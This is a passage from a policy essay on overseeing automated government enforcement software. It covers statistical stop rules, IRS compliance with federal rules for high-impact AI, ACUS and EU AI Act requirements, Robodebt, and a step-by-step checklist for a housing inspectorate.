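A well-chosen measure can become unsuitable as circumstances change, so an agency should set a date for reviewing the system. But officials may treat the review as a formality, and a lot can go wrong before then. In Australia, the decision to pause automated benefit cancellations came more than two years after the law on cancelling benefits changed.

With a stop rule, an agency decides in advance what result will make it suspend the software. Suppose officials re-decide 200 randomly chosen penalties each month, and the agency suspends the software if more than 20 are wrong. If the true error rate is 5 per cent, the chance of a needless suspension is about 1 per cent a year. If the rate rises to 15 per cent, the agency has about a 97 per cent chance of suspending the software in the first month.

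Smaller samples make the rule much less reliable. If officials check 20 penalties a month and allow up to two errors, software with a 5 per cent error rate has about a 60 per cent chance of being suspended needlessly within a year. Software with a 15 per cent error rate will still pass the check in about two months out of five.

The agency also needs a plan for a suspension. A welfare agency can usually keep paying people until staff have reviewed their cases, but a housing inspectorate cannot leave boilers unchecked, so it needs to fall back on an older inspection list or its inspectors' judgement.

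American agencies already have a different kind of stop rule. According to ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation*, the Office of Management and Budget gave federal agencies until April 2026 to adopt minimum safeguards for "high-impact" AI, and agencies must stop using any that falls short. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) then examined five high-impact systems that help the IRS select its work. Two had no documented impact assessment, and the assessments for the other three followed older guidance.

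FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* reports that four of the five also had no testing records. IRS staff said they had checked the data, so the systems may be sound. The IRS promised to complete assessments for its "currently deployed" systems by November 2026. It therefore seems to have kept them running after the rule's deadline, although the rule's purpose was to make agencies assess such systems or stop using them.

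Safeguards like these need people to run them. FedScoop's *IRS cuts may mean agency’s ‘AI efforts will not succeed,’ GAO says* reports that the IRS's research division lost 63 people who had worked on AI. GAO warned that the IRS might deploy systems without the resources to ensure that staff used them responsibly.

### What official rules leave out

An agency could follow most official guidance on automated enforcement and still choose a measure that defeats the law's purpose. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) made its most specific recommendations in ACUS's *Using Algorithmic Tools in Regulatory Enforcement* (2024). Their eight paragraphs advise agencies to:

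1. consider a tool's likely effects on accuracy, bias, rights and public trust;
2. assess its risks, including the quality of its data, and set up oversight;
3. train the staff who use it;
4. tell people when it provided a meaningful basis for action against them;
5. list such tools on their websites;
6. consult the people affected;
7. give them a way to complain;
8. share information with other agencies through the council of chief AI officers.

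None of these paragraphs covers how an agency should choose the figure by which it judges a tool, or what happens when staff or regulated firms try to improve that figure. The advice on data quality might lead an official to look for false entries, and complaints might reveal a bad measure. *The Perils and Promise of AI in Regulatory Enforcement*, an essay by an ACUS official in The Regulatory Review, argues that the recommendations will help agencies keep their tools in line with their legal mandates. They seem likely to help with bias and secrecy, but Wisconsin could have followed all eight and still dropped awkward cases from its SNAP sample.

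OMB's newer guidance comes a little closer. ExecutiveGov says the required impact assessments must cover a system's intended purpose, data quality and potential effects. An official who writes down the purpose may notice that the measure doesn't fit it, but none of the requirements ExecutiveGov describes would make her compare the two. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that even basic facts were missing from the IRS's inventory, which left out some uses of AI and did not always identify the benefits of those it listed.

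The European Union's AI Act goes further for systems it classes as high-risk, including those public authorities use to decide who qualifies for benefits. Developers must explain why their performance metrics are appropriate and test the system against metrics set in advance. They must also help human reviewers avoid relying too heavily on the system's output. The EU has postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2027. Software that ranks flats for inspection would probably fall outside the high-risk list, and the Act's preamble says systems for administrative tax proceedings shouldn't count as law enforcement. Even where the duties apply, a developer could justify a metric that later fails because a minister ties an agency's budget to it.

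In Australia, the Royal Commission on Robodebt recommended a consistent legal framework for automated government services. Under it, people would have a clear way to challenge decisions, and independent experts could examine the rules in the software. The Commission also proposed a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. The government began consulting on a framework in November 2024. Outside experts could well have spotted Robodebt's income averaging. But neither recommendation covers how an agency should measure success, which for Robodebt had largely meant savings.

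### A checklist for the housing inspectorate

The order matters, because later steps cannot repair a mistake in the purpose or the choice of measure.

1. **State the purpose and what would count as failure.** The council wants fewer tenants to suffer injuries at home. It will reopen the housing code if hospitals still treat more than 180 a year in three years' time.
2. **Test the code before the software.** Inspectors list dangers that the code misses, starting with unlit stairs, and report them to the council.
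3. **Try to cheat.** Before launch, a few inspectors and a cooperative landlord spend a day looking for ways to improve each figure without making a flat safer. The inspectorate closes the cheapest loopholes first. It avoids dictating every step of an inspection, which would stop good inspectors from using their judgement.
4. **Choose what the software predicts.** It estimates the harm that a visit could prevent, and learns only from full inspections. An unanswered letter doesn't count as a violation.
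5. **Take the reward off closures.** The council drops its target of 3,000. Managers still see closures, alongside the number of serious hazards dealt with and the time tenants wait for urgent repairs.
6. **Divide the visits.** The software chooses 500 of every 1,000, inspectors 350 and a lottery 150. The inspectorate keeps a record of who or what chose each flat.
7. **Work out what the checks cost.** If a full check takes four hours, 150 random flats will take 600 hours, in which inspectors could have dealt with 60 serious hazards. The old target led them to neglect 400 a year, so the checks will pay for themselves if they prevent 15 per cent of a loss that size. Any hazards they uncover are a bonus.
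8. **Test the reviewers.** An official with the power to overrule the software reads each penalty notice before it goes out. Managers add cases with known answers and record how many mistakes she catches and how many she makes.
9. **Give landlords the facts.** Each notice states the evidence and how to challenge it. The inspectorate logs every challenge, including those it settles early.
10. **Set the stop rule.** If the software has missed violations in 15 or more of the 150 random flats, the inspectorate suspends it, and inspectors choose the flats themselves until someone has found the cause. The city's auditor makes the decision, because her job doesn't depend on the inspectorate's figures.
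11. **Fix a review date.** After a year, the council compares the injuries, the random checks and the reported figures. It repeats the attempt to cheat with different people, and drops any safeguard that has cost more than it prevented.
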